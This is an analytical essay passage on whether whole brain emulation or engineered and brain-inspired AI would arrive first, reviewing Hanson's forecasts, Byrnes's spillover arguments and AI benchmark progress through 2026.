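People discussing the event online argued about which technology would arrive first. One commenter, evidently Tim Tyler since he linked to *Against Whole Brain Emulation* as his own work, called "emulations first" a "pretty crazy idea" and complained that people treated Hanson's scenario too politely. Another, who leaned towards Yudkowsky, said that it didn't seem obviously crazy and asked for an explanation. A third was writing a survey paper in defence of emulation. He compared the task to landing on the Moon as it looked in about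 1962, when the remaining work was mostly a matter of scale, though he thought emulation would take much longer than a decade.

The Moon comparison assumes the basic science is known. That was roughly true of rockets in 1962, when people had already orbited the Earth. Emulation had no equivalent achievement in 2011. Biologists had published most of the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but 25 years later nobody had turned it into a model that behaved like the worm.

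## 2011 to 2026: whether brain research would produce brain-inspired AI first

Hanson forecast that neuroscience would progress well for decades while AI progressed slowly. One reply is that this combination is unlikely, because anyone who learns enough about brains to copy one will probably find out how brains learn along the way. Somebody could then write a program that learns the same way but doesn't contain any person's memories. This brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation, even if all the research towards emulation succeeded.

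This is the spillover argument, and it has four steps:

1. To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring and good models of its cells, including the rules by which synapses change.
2. While they are getting these, they discover the principles by which the brain learns.
3. A program built on those principles needs less than a faithful copy does.
4. Somebody builds that program before the emulators have finished.

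Step 1 follows from what emulation is. Step 2 is an empirical claim about neuroscience, and the step people disagree about most. Step 3 is partly true by definition, since a program that copies nobody doesn't need anyone's synapse strengths, but whether engineers can invent substitutes for the parts of the brain they don't understand is an empirical question. Step 4 is also empirical, and depends on how many people try and how much work the emulators still have to do.

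Brain research has already led to brain-inspired AI on a small scale. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found some cells that respond to an edge at one angle in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of these two kinds of unit, and it learned to recognise handwritten characters. Its descendants, called convolutional networks, came to dominate computer vision in the 2010s. Fukushima used one principle from the cat's brain without needing its wiring diagram, and nobody has yet emulated a cat's brain.

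### The 2011 workshop and Bostrom's worry

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its Singularity Summit in 2011, and Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report. The participants wanted to know whether speeding up emulation would make the world safer. They thought brain-inspired AI was likely to arrive before emulation. They decided against speeding up emulation, even though they gave humanity only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first, mainly because they thought work on emulation would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected these opinions, so the workshop shows what a small group of interested people believed and is not much evidence that they were right.

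When the report came out, one reader didn't see why brain-inspired AI should come first. He agreed that researchers will have models of single neurons before they have a whole brain, but said a neuron is about as far from a mind as a transistor is from an AI program. Another reader answered that evolution has already shaped neurons into good parts for building intelligence, which nobody has done for transistors, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together. The example helps only if people can tell which features of the arrangement matter, and that isn't obvious from a wiring diagram with trillions of connections.

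Bostrom made a weaker claim in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he regarded emulation and brain-inspired AI as coupled, so that people trying to build an emulation might get brain-inspired AI. He thought this would probably be bad. In Eth's account, brain-inspired AI would be messier than AI written from scratch, and therefore harder to align with human values, and would lack a copied person's compassion. Bostrom could worry about this outcome without thinking it the most likely one, but anyone who uses the spillover argument to predict which technology arrives first has to show that it is the most likely.

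Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* mentions earlier concerns that the neuroscience behind emulation might make AI more capable without making it safer. It adds that emulation researchers reached no consensus on this.

### What each kind of AI needs

Eth set out in 2017 what each of the three routes would require.

| | AI from scratch | Brain-inspired AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
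| Computers | Needed | Needed | Needed, and probably more of them, because the model has to simulate many biological details |
| Knowledge | AI research | Neuroscience, especially concepts | Neuroscience, especially details |
| Probes that work inside a living brain at the scale of a synapse | Not needed | Helpful, but probably not essential | Probably essential |

Eth thought emulation would have to wait for probes that don't exist yet, because so much of the brain's computing happens inside cells and synapses. Neurons use about ten common neurotransmitters and some 200 less common signalling chemicals, and they can affect each other without a synapse, through electric fields or chemicals that drift between cells. No existing instrument can measure all this at once. Electron microscopes require dead tissue, MRI is too coarse, and an electrode attached to a single cell doesn't record the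 rest of the circuit. Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped to fill the gap with experiments on living neurons in a dish, but Eth doubted that cells behave the same way there as in a brain.

Developers of brain-inspired AI have an advantage over people trying to emulate a brain, who have to find out what the brain does. If the AI developers don't know how the brain does part of a task, they can write a different algorithm that does the same job.

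If brain-inspired AI needed only things that emulation also needs, it could not possibly arrive later:

T(brain-inspired AI) ≤ T(emulation)

Eth thought that brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding than emulation does. Hanson's whole case was that researchers could collect the details before they grasped the concepts. The spillover argument, that brain research would produce brain-inspired AI first, therefore fails if researchers can emulate a brain without understanding much about how it works. Several people who know the field well have concluded that they can't.

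### Koene on testing a copy

One of them is Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who founded Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation. According to MIRI's *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), his work since 1994 has included bringing together experts and projects that could advance the field. (MIRI is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

About a decade after the workshop, Koene said on a podcast that he used to emphasise that people could copy a brain without fully understanding it. He now found this a bit naive, because it assumes that the builders have collected the right data, turned it into the right numbers and put those into the right model, all of which they have to test. If they built a copy of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, from the brain of a man called Steve, they would have to check that it works like a human hippocampus before they could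 ask whether it is Steve's. To do that, they would need to know how a human hippocampus works. Koene still thought they could copy what makes Steve Steve without understanding it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, took this to mean that people would understand the brain's algorithms before they could emulate it. He agreed, but his main reason was that emulation is much harder. He guessed that emulation was something like 100 years away, but wouldn't rule out AI based on the brain's algorithms in 20 or 30.

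Koene's point doesn't go quite that far. A person can test a pocket calculator by typing in sums, without knowing how its circuits add. Likewise, neuroscientists might know that a healthy hippocampus produces certain rhythms and that damage to it prevents new memories, yet still be unable to write a program that does its job. This knowledge is enough to reject a bad copy, but to repair it the builders may need to know what each part is for.

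### Milk and nausea

Byrnes collected evidence for this in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He contrasts two kinds of program that an emulation project might produce. One is a vast list of numbered neurons, with their measured properties and connections, and nobody can say what any of it is for. The other resembles unusually complicated machine-learning software. It has readable learning algorithms with sensibly named variables, and the scan of a particular person supplies the enormous tables of numbers that those algorithms work on. Byrnes thinks only the second kind is realistic. If he is right, anyone who has such a program can discard the tables and train the algorithms from scratch, which gives them brain-inspired AI.

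His first example concerns breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus (a small region deep in the brain) fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast release milk. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, so researchers wanted to explain how they fire together. According to the neuroscientist Gareth Leng, whose group worked on the problem, finding an explanation took another twenty years after the experiments that first defined the question. In the model the group published in 2008, the neurons release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as a neuron's inputs. These chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue and act on neighbouring cells.

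Someone who emulated this region from a wiring diagram and standard cell models would not reproduce the bursts that release milk. The diagram shows no connections between the cells, so each cell in the model would fire independently. She would easily notice the fault if she knew to expect a burst every few minutes, but otherwise she would just see a lot of neurons firing. Leng's colleagues knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce and had unusually easy access to these cells, but they still needed decades.

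A programmer who knows what the cells are for, and only wants their effect, can write one line that releases some oxytocin every few minutes during suckling. Someone building a brain emulation could use the same line if she knew this too, but she would then be relying on an understanding of the cells instead of copying them without it.

The second example is learning to avoid a food. If you eat something new and feel sick a few hours later, you may dislike that food from then on. This is odd because the usual rules for changing a synapse depend on signals that arrive within a fraction of a second of each other. In 2015 two researchers described a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, a region involved in taste. A new taste sets off two chemical processes inside its neurons, which begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One has ended after about three hours and the other after about eight. The nausea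 presumably acts on neurons still altered by these processes.

This would make it hard to measure how such a neuron responds. Suppose an experimenter gives the same stimulus to two apparently identical cells from two animals, and one synapse strengthens while the other doesn't. The cause is that one animal tasted something new five hours earlier, but her recordings cover only the last few seconds, so she attributes the difference to noise. Byrnes doesn't much mind if an emulated person can't learn to dislike oysters, but he suspects that similar slow processes contribute to ordinary thought, for instance by making an idea easier to recall if you were using it three hours ago, and that an emulated scientist would need them.

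Both examples are good evidence that a plausible set of measurements can miss something important, but weaker evidence that brain-inspired AI would arrive before brain emulation. Understanding how the body releases milk doesn't teach anyone how to build an AI, and an emulation project might have to solve hundreds of similar puzzles without discovering the principles of intelligence. Leng's group also built the behaviour up from the properties of single cells, so the problem was solvable, though slow to solve.

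### Counting the parts

Byrnes relates his examples to the order of arrival by comparing two numbers. N is the number of different low-level components, such as types of neuron, that an emulator has to measure separately. M is the number of different functional parts that someone has to understand to know how the brain's algorithms work. Hanson's bet that cells are simpler than brains amounts to claiming that N is much smaller than M. Byrnes suspects that the two are about equal, because the brain is full of strange components. For example, the thalamus has junctions where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal out through a dendrite.

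He also argues that M can't exceed a few thousand, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these must specify the whole body as well as the brain's design. But the same genes must also specify the cell types, so the gene count limits N too and doesn't show whether M or N is larger.

A better reason to favour brain-inspired AI is that its builders can ignore most of M. According to Byrnes, a few large regions, including the cortex and the cerebellum, do most of the learning, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small, specialised circuits. Engineers might need only the learning regions to build a program that learns as people do. Emulating a whole person requires nearly everything, since a person's motives depend on those small circuits. Even if N and M are equal, then, emulation takes more work.

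Byrnes expected a gap between understanding the brain and emulating it. The builders might discover that their scan had missed something and have to go back to collect it. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might also differ from the way neurons run them, in which case the builders would have to translate a person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses. But he thought that if someone had already stored a complete human connectome by the time people understood the brain, emulation could arrive at almost the same time as brain-inspired AI. He also thought that any period with emulations but no brain-inspired AI would last a couple of years at most.

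### Training a network to imitate a brain

Builders might be able to avoid both measuring the brain cell by cell and understanding how it works. In the discussion of Koene's interview, one participant suggested recording a great deal of a person's brain activity and behaviour and training a neural network to predict what comes next. The network would then run on its own predictions. He thought this might work before other routes to human-level AI, because it is easier to train a network to imitate a trained network than to train one from scratch. His example was DistilBERT, a smaller language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT.

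A commenter on Byrnes's later post, who had discussed the idea in a workshop group on "lo-fi uploading", proposed trying it on mice. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors and train a network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved like the real one. They would then train a second network to derive the first network's settings from a scan of a mouse's brain. The commenter thought this did not strictly require neuroscience, though knowing something about brains would make the training more efficient.

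One of Byrnes's two objections to the version for humans was that it wouldn't produce an emulation. If someone kissed you when you were nine and you never thought about it during the recording, the network couldn't learn about it. Somebody would have to look for the memory in your synapses. Many of the signals behind hunger, pain and other motives also pass through deep parts of the brain that are hard to record. The proposal for mice partly avoids this objection because it includes a scan, but researchers would still have to show that a network can infer memories from a scan.

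Byrnes's other objection was about data. He argued that if neural networks can reach human level at all, engineers can train them on something like 100,000 years of online video, whereas recordings of brain activity are scarce and expensive. If they can't, adding brain recordings probably won't change that. This doesn't quite follow, since a small amount of very informative data might still help. But the comparison with DistilBERT also supports Byrnes. Its makers could give BERT as many sentences as they liked and read off the probability it assigned to every possible word, which researchers can't do with a brain.

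### Whether half an emulation would help AI developers

More recently, a critic of emulation research argued on the discussion site LessWrong that the work is dangerous until it is almost complete. Long before a project can emulate a whole person, it will be able to copy, for example, a single neuron accurately over long periods or a small piece of cortex. AI companies could enlarge that piece and use ordinary training to fill in whatever is missing. This would be much easier than finishing the emulation, because the result would only have to work, not remain human. The critic concluded that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad.

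This adds a mechanism to step 3. A copied piece of cortex might be useful as a component even if nobody understands how the cortex works or why the copy learns. The copy would have to include the slow changes in synapses and genes, though. The critic agreed that a model without them might behave like a person for half a minute but could not form new ideas, and would be about as useful as existing language models.

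Byrnes accepted the main point about projects that aim at a true human emulation, but he disagreed about connectomes, which he thought worth funding. In his view the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on it, along with a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A map of the rest would add little. It would also show the wiring at a single moment, after the learning has happened, which is an indirect way to find out how the learning works. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully describe only about ten more each year. A connectome would speed that up and might show how the brain produces drives such as compassion, which he hoped would help people make AI safe.

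Byrnes's disagreement matters for both the order of arrival and safety. If he is right, the spillover into brain-inspired AI doesn't come from mapping brains, because people could work out the cortex's learning algorithm from smaller studies whether or not anyone pursues emulation. Stopping emulation research would then do little to delay brain-inspired AI, and a crash programme to map the human brain might let emulation catch up a little.

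Another participant doubted that a detailed scan would teach anyone how intelligence works. He pointed out that engineers can already inspect every number inside a large language model, and this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. People can also copy a language model far faster than they can understand it, since anyone with the file can duplicate it in minutes. That supports Hanson's side against step 2. But a copied file runs at once on a computer of the same kind, whereas biologists had the roundworm's wiring for decades without learning how to run it or build a better AI from it.

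### What AI has taken from brains so far

The record since Hubel and Wiesel gives the spillover argument only modest support. Sometimes AI research helped explain the brain instead. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, developed a method by which a program learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. In 1997 neuroscientists reported that dopamine cells in monkeys fire in much the way this method predicts. They recognised the pattern because engineers had already invented the method. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation developed the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, without deriving it from a map of anyone's brain.

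The critic on LessWrong conceded that neuroscience had not contributed much to AI, and said this was because neuroscience hadn't got very far yet. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, since the spillover can always be predicted for later. Some supporters of emulation also expect this spillover and count it as a benefit. The Asimov Press essay compares brain models to the laboratory tools that let chemists borrow drugs from nature, in the hope that the models will let people find nature's solutions to computing problems and use them elsewhere.

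The argument that brain research would produce brain-inspired AI before an emulation matters mainly if machine learning stalls. If machine learning can reach human level without help from neuroscience, engineered AI can come first anyway. If it stalls, neuroscientists would have decades to finish an emulation, but those are also the decades when their research would be most likely to produce the ideas AI researchers lack.

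As a rough illustration, suppose someone gives machine learning a 30% chance of stalling long enough for emulation to overtake it, and assumes that emulation then comes first unless brain research produces brain-inspired AI sooner. If brain research has a 50% chance of doing so, emulation's overall chance of coming first falls from 30% to 15%. For someone who thinks a stall is only 2% likely, the chance falls from 2% to 1%, so the spillover argument makes little difference.

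## 2012 to 2026: Hanson's estimate of slow AI progress and the record of machine learning

Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first depends on engineered AI taking a very long time. He thought emulation would take roughly a century, but wrote in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that this date wasn't central to his case. He argued that emulation could take many centuries and still come first, because at past rates of progress the usual methods of AI would also take centuries. By "usual methods" he meant algorithms that people write by hand, and he explicitly included statistical ones. He based this estimate on what AI researchers told him about their own fields.

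### How Hanson arrived at two to four centuries

In August 2012 Hanson went back to a conference on the use of probability in AI, his old field, and considered how far the field had come in about twenty years. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true, and 7.9% as describing something important in the video.

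In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that the field had come 5 to 10% of the way from where it stood twenty years earlier to human-level ability. He had noticed no acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

The rest is arithmetic. If a field covers a fraction p of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, the whole distance takes

T = 20 / p years

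which is 200 years if p is 10% and 400 years if it is 5%. Twenty of those years had already passed, so in 2012 between 180 and 380 remained. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson gave two to four centuries as the time it would take half of AI's subfields to reach human level. He added that a broadly capable AI would probably need longer, since it would require human-level ability in most of them.

Hanson asked about past progress for two reasons. Forecasters can't predict when AI will arrive from computer speeds alone, because "AI takes software, not just hardware," as MIRI quoted him in a discussion of forecasting methods. Researchers also know the past of their own subfield better than the future of AI as a whole. He asked them to judge each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can pick out the topics that went well.

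Over the next five years he put the same question to researchers he met and added their answers to his post.

| Date added | Researcher and field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy | 5% | None |
| Dec 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| Oct 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
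| Oct 2013 | Claire Cardie, language | 20% | Not given |
| Oct 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the 20 years began | Not given |
| May 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Sept 2014 | Timothy Meese, early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| Jan 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Jan 2015 | Margaret Boden, no particular field | 5% | Not given |
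| July 2015 | David Kelley, big data | 5% | Faster in the last two or three years |
| Apr 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| July 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| Sept 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Peter Norvig of Google gave no percentage, but said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy fairly described the sample as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Hanson's first estimate, published in 2012, rested on his own judgement and that of a few colleagues in one field.

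### A constant speed and a known distance

The calculation assumes that researchers know where human level is, and their answers about constraint satisfaction suggest that they don't. An example of constraint satisfaction is drawing up a school timetable in which no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Faltings thought programs had surpassed people at such problems before the twenty years began. Kautz thought programs were level with people then and had since moved ahead. Rossi, an expert in the same area, thought they had covered a tenth of the distance to human level. Presumably she had a harder version of the task in mind. If experts can disagree this much about a fairly well-defined puzzle, a percentage for "language" or "reasoning by analogy" isn't very informative.

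The assumption of constant speed has an even larger effect. A field that had covered 5% of the distance to human level by 2012, at a quarter of a percent a year, would need another 380 years at that speed. If its speed doubled every ten years from then on, it would need about 48 years, and if its speed doubled every five years, it would need about 29, reaching human level in 2041. The estimate of centuries therefore depends on the report of "no noticeable acceleration" being accurate.

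The later answers Hanson collected cast doubt on that report. Before 2014, nobody in the table had noticed any acceleration. From May 2014 on, four people said that their fields had sped up and two said that theirs had slowed down. Three of the four dated the change to the previous few years, which puts its start between 2011 and 2013. Neural networks took off in the same period, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually treated as the start of the deep learning boom, appeared in 2012. So Hanson was collecting early signs of the change himself, though nobody could have judged from a few remarks in a casual survey how large it would be.

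A larger and more systematic survey also asked researchers how far their fields had come. Their answers imply about 36 years to human-level AI, while a similar calculation from the answers Hanson collected gives 372 years. Questions about past progress tend to give later dates than asking researchers directly when AI will arrive. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, from the AI forecasting organisation AI Impacts, suggests some possible reasons. One is that researchers don't think of steady exponential growth as "acceleration". Another is that they expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce AI with the full range of human skills, without the slower subfields having to catch up.

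If researchers did expect that, they disagreed with an important step in the argument of Hanson's book. He assumed that most subfields had to reach human-level ability separately before anyone could build a human-level AI. This conjunctive argument has the same weakness as the one against emulation, because a single improvement can speed up several components at once.

### What trained systems had done by late 2026

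If progress continued at a constant speed, Cardie's answer implied that language programs would reach human level around 2093, and Kautz's implied about 2196. By 2026 the same general method, training a large neural network on an enormous amount of data, had produced programs that could hold a conversation, translate, write software and prove theorems.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which still leaves a roughly fiftyfold increase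 in 29 months.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The trend also doesn't fit into Hanson's formula, because we don't know what fraction of the way to human level a two-day task represents.

Progress in mathematics has been even more abrupt. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with known answers. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the organisation that runs the test corrected or removed many faulty problems in between.

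Models have also gone beyond problems with known answers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it has not made public. Many include proofs that a computer can check. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying in September 2026 that he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and that he still unloads the dishwasher. This is his opinion about his own future, but the contrast between mathematical and physical work fits the answers Hanson collected, in which robotic grasping had one of the lowest scores. So far, Hanson's estimates have held up much better for robotic manipulation than for language.

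The evidence about AI research is harder to interpret. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports an outside test in which Claude models worked on two questions from unpublished research papers. The models did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that a program can carry out experiments well and still fail to produce research that experts accept.

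### What nobody has shown yet

By late 2026, none of this had changed the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects it to double every few months once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as human workers. If that means every three months, the economy would grow 60 times as fast as it does today.

Models also can't yet do long jobs reliably on their own. METR's headline figure is for tasks that a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept from a worker. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But according to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in.

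*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes both kinds of evidence. It lists METR's graph and a breakthrough in mathematics, along with the fact that AI "still struggles to run a business". Running a business takes months and constantly presents new problems, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

Reports of such failures quickly become outdated, though. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) mentioned findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. By July, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #175* was reporting that scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of such projects, had risen sharply with Anthropic's Claude Fable.

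Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a smaller test. A researcher gave Claude tasks from his own work and judged whether he would use the results. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but the interface was full of factual errors. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine at first, but it had so many small faults that he would rather have rewritten it himself. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the test is weak evidence of what AI could do by late 2026. Its standard is still useful, because a draft that looks good saves no labour if somebody has to rewrite it.

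### Whose predictions did better

By 2026, engineered AI had advanced much faster than Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries would suggest, though this doesn't mean Yudkowsky's reasoning was right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was fairly new, compares predictions from their debate with what had happened since. It concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall, but Yudkowsky was better at predicting which technology would come first.

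The result was only weak evidence against Hanson's earlier view, because both men had given very wide ranges of dates and Hanson had thought emulation only a little more likely to come first. It is stronger evidence against his later claim that ems would come first even if they took many centuries.

The review favors Hanson's view on computing power. Yudkowsky thought that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one, with the right program. Hanson wrote that AI's successes came when hardware got cheap enough for people to use old methods more vigorously. AlexNet was a success of that kind. Its makers used graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network in about a week.

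According to the review, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020. That is 16 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 65,000. Some commenters thought this undervalued better algorithms, because small models now match much larger ones from a few years earlier.

Hanson was right about computing power, but his view of what drives AI was a reason to expect his own estimate of its speed to be too low. If AI advances when people can afford more computing, it should advance faster once somebody is willing to pay for much larger computers. Suppose that progress depends on the number of times the computing power used for training doubles, and that before 2012 it doubled about every two years. Doubling every six months would make progress four times as fast and cut the remaining 180 to 380 years to between 45 and 95.

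Hanson's answer is that computing power grows exponentially while automation grows steadily. This is one of the topics listed in the notes to his podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*. If a thousandfold increase in computing has only ever produced a modest increase in useful automation, the next thousandfold increase may do the same. Whether large language models fit that pattern depends on whether we measure progress by test scores or by effects on jobs.

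The review slightly favors Hanson on the importance of content. Language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written, and the paper that describes Google's PaLM 2 credits 18 people for work on data, more than for the design of the network. The best evidence for Yudkowsky is AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 taught itself to play Go better than any human without seeing any human games. Hanson called this weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could make fast progress without much content. According to the review, neither man has a clear win, and Hanson's advantage depends on whether language models matter more than game-playing programs for the future of general intelligence.

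Progress since 2012 also looks more like many small improvements than the handful of deep insights Yudkowsky expected. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 because of many little changes. Hanson had assumed such progress would be slow, but it was fast because thousands of people were making improvements, and an improvement to one kind of network usually helped with language, images and speech. Hanson had predicted that AI systems would become more alike and that improvements would spread between them.

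Hanson underestimated how general AI systems would be. He expected human-level ability to come one subfield at a time, but companies found a method that advanced many subfields together. A commenter on the review judged that Yudkowsky had an "obvious advantage" on general architectures and short timelines, and that Hanson had one on computing, investment and large projects that sell their output. Of these issues, generality matters most to whether engineered AI or brain emulation arrives first.

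Yudkowsky hadn't fully foreseen this either. In comments from September 2021, he wrote that AI based on deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. In another discussion at about that time, he treated the same surprise as support for his side, saying that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own position was. The review searched the 2008 debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise widely and mostly didn't find one. He can reasonably say that events moved in his direction, but he didn't predict how that would happen.

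### Copying what people write

Training a language model looks more like Hanson's idea of copying than Yudkowsky's idea of engineering. A model starts as a network of random numbers. A program shows it a passage that a person wrote, has it guess the next word (or part of a word), and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. The program repeats this trillions of times. Engineers choose the network's design and the learning rule, but they don't write down how to translate French or what a kidney does, and they can explain only a little of what the final numbers mean.

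Language models fit Hanson's view of when people copy something without understanding it. Their makers want them to respond to text roughly as people do, and care much less about how they do it. The engineers understood their learning method but not the models it produced, whereas Yudkowsky had expected understanding to come first.

Language models copy human behaviour without copying the brain, so building them required no brain scans or cell models. Training needs only examples of the behaviour, and the internet already held an enormous number of them. Hanson was right that people might build something useful by copying what they couldn't explain, but he didn't foresee that they could do this with human writing long before they could emulate a brain.

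In Hanson's comparison, old software can be rewritten or run on an emulator. Training is a third option, in which an automatic search finds a new program that gives similar outputs. The result isn't a copy of any particular person, but this hardly matters to an employer. A firm that needs an accountant wants someone who can do the accounts and doesn't need a particular person's memories.

Imitation is also only part of how models are trained. Companies now give them mathematical and programming problems and reinforce whatever reasoning leads to answers that a computer verifies as correct. A model trained this way can find solutions that no person ever wrote down, such as new proofs, though it first learned mathematics from human writing.

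### What Hanson thinks now

In September 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Large language models don't seem to have changed his mind much. He answered a question from Blaze Media in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150, and he offered to bet that it wouldn't arrive within thirty years. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

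Hanson explained that he had seen this sort of excitement before. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be close to human ability, and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI. He was wrong, and he later noticed that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He thinks our minds feel simple to us because we can't see most of their complexity, so we misjudge how far AI is from matching them.

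This is a good reason to distrust a demonstration, but a weaker reason to distrust the record since 2023, because METR and others now give successive models the same kinds of task and measure how much they improve. Those measurements have their own problems, but people who rely on them aren't judging how far AI has to go by how impressed they feel.

In a July 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Hanson still said that human-level AI could take a hundred years. *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis* records that he judges AI by the share of jobs it can do more cheaply than people, and that he thought it "not at all crazy" that people would still be better at some jobs in 2100.

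Shapira preferred to track how many kinds of problems AI can handle and how well it handles them. His example was self-driving cars, which could drive in San Francisco before they had replaced many drivers. By his measure, progress was speeding up. Hanson asked for a theory explaining why he should track anything other than jobs.

Shapira's measure is better for detecting a change early, because a machine has to be able to do a job before anyone can replace a worker with it. Hanson's measure is less likely to overstate progress, since a program that does well on every test but needs somebody to check all its work will score highly on Shapira's measure but barely raise Hanson's.

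Hanson also argued in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that software "rots" faster than brains do. Programmers build large systems out of separate modules, which makes the systems quick to write, but after years of patches and extensions, every change risks breaking something else. He argued that brains rot more slowly because they are much better integrated. He expected that for a long time to come, artificial software would need unrealistically large investments to match brains at what they do best.

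This fits the hand-written software Hanson had in mind better than it fits a large language model. A trained network is one mass of numbers with few clean divisions, which makes it more like his description of a brain. Companies also don't have to patch one network for decades, because they can train a new one, and they often do despite the expense.

In the same post, Hanson raised his estimate of the chance that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide to the future from at least 5% to 80%. The new figure includes futures in which engineered AI arrives before emulation. He assumed that no single team would suddenly invent a machine able to do almost everything, and that computers would take over mental work gradually. Even if computers did most of that work by the time ems arrived, ems might still do some tasks better or more cheaply. He thought much of his book would apply even if ems earned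 only 10% of the world's income. Hanson could therefore be wrong about which technology comes first and still be right about much of what he expects ems to do.

According to AISafety.info, Hanson still expected in 2024 that cheap brain emulations would arrive before engineered AI. His blog posts from September and October 2026 are mostly about morality and cultural drift, and none of their titles mentions emulation. His known position on the order of arrival therefore predates the results of 2025 and 2026.

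Test scores alone might not have changed Hanson's estimate. He told Blaze Media that the time to worry about AI displacing people would be when AI earned a large fraction of what the world pays for work. That fraction was then very low, and he said it had been rising very slowly. AI companies' revenues have since grown quickly but are still tiny compared with the world's wages.

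## 2012 to 2026: who pays for each route, and when it pays back

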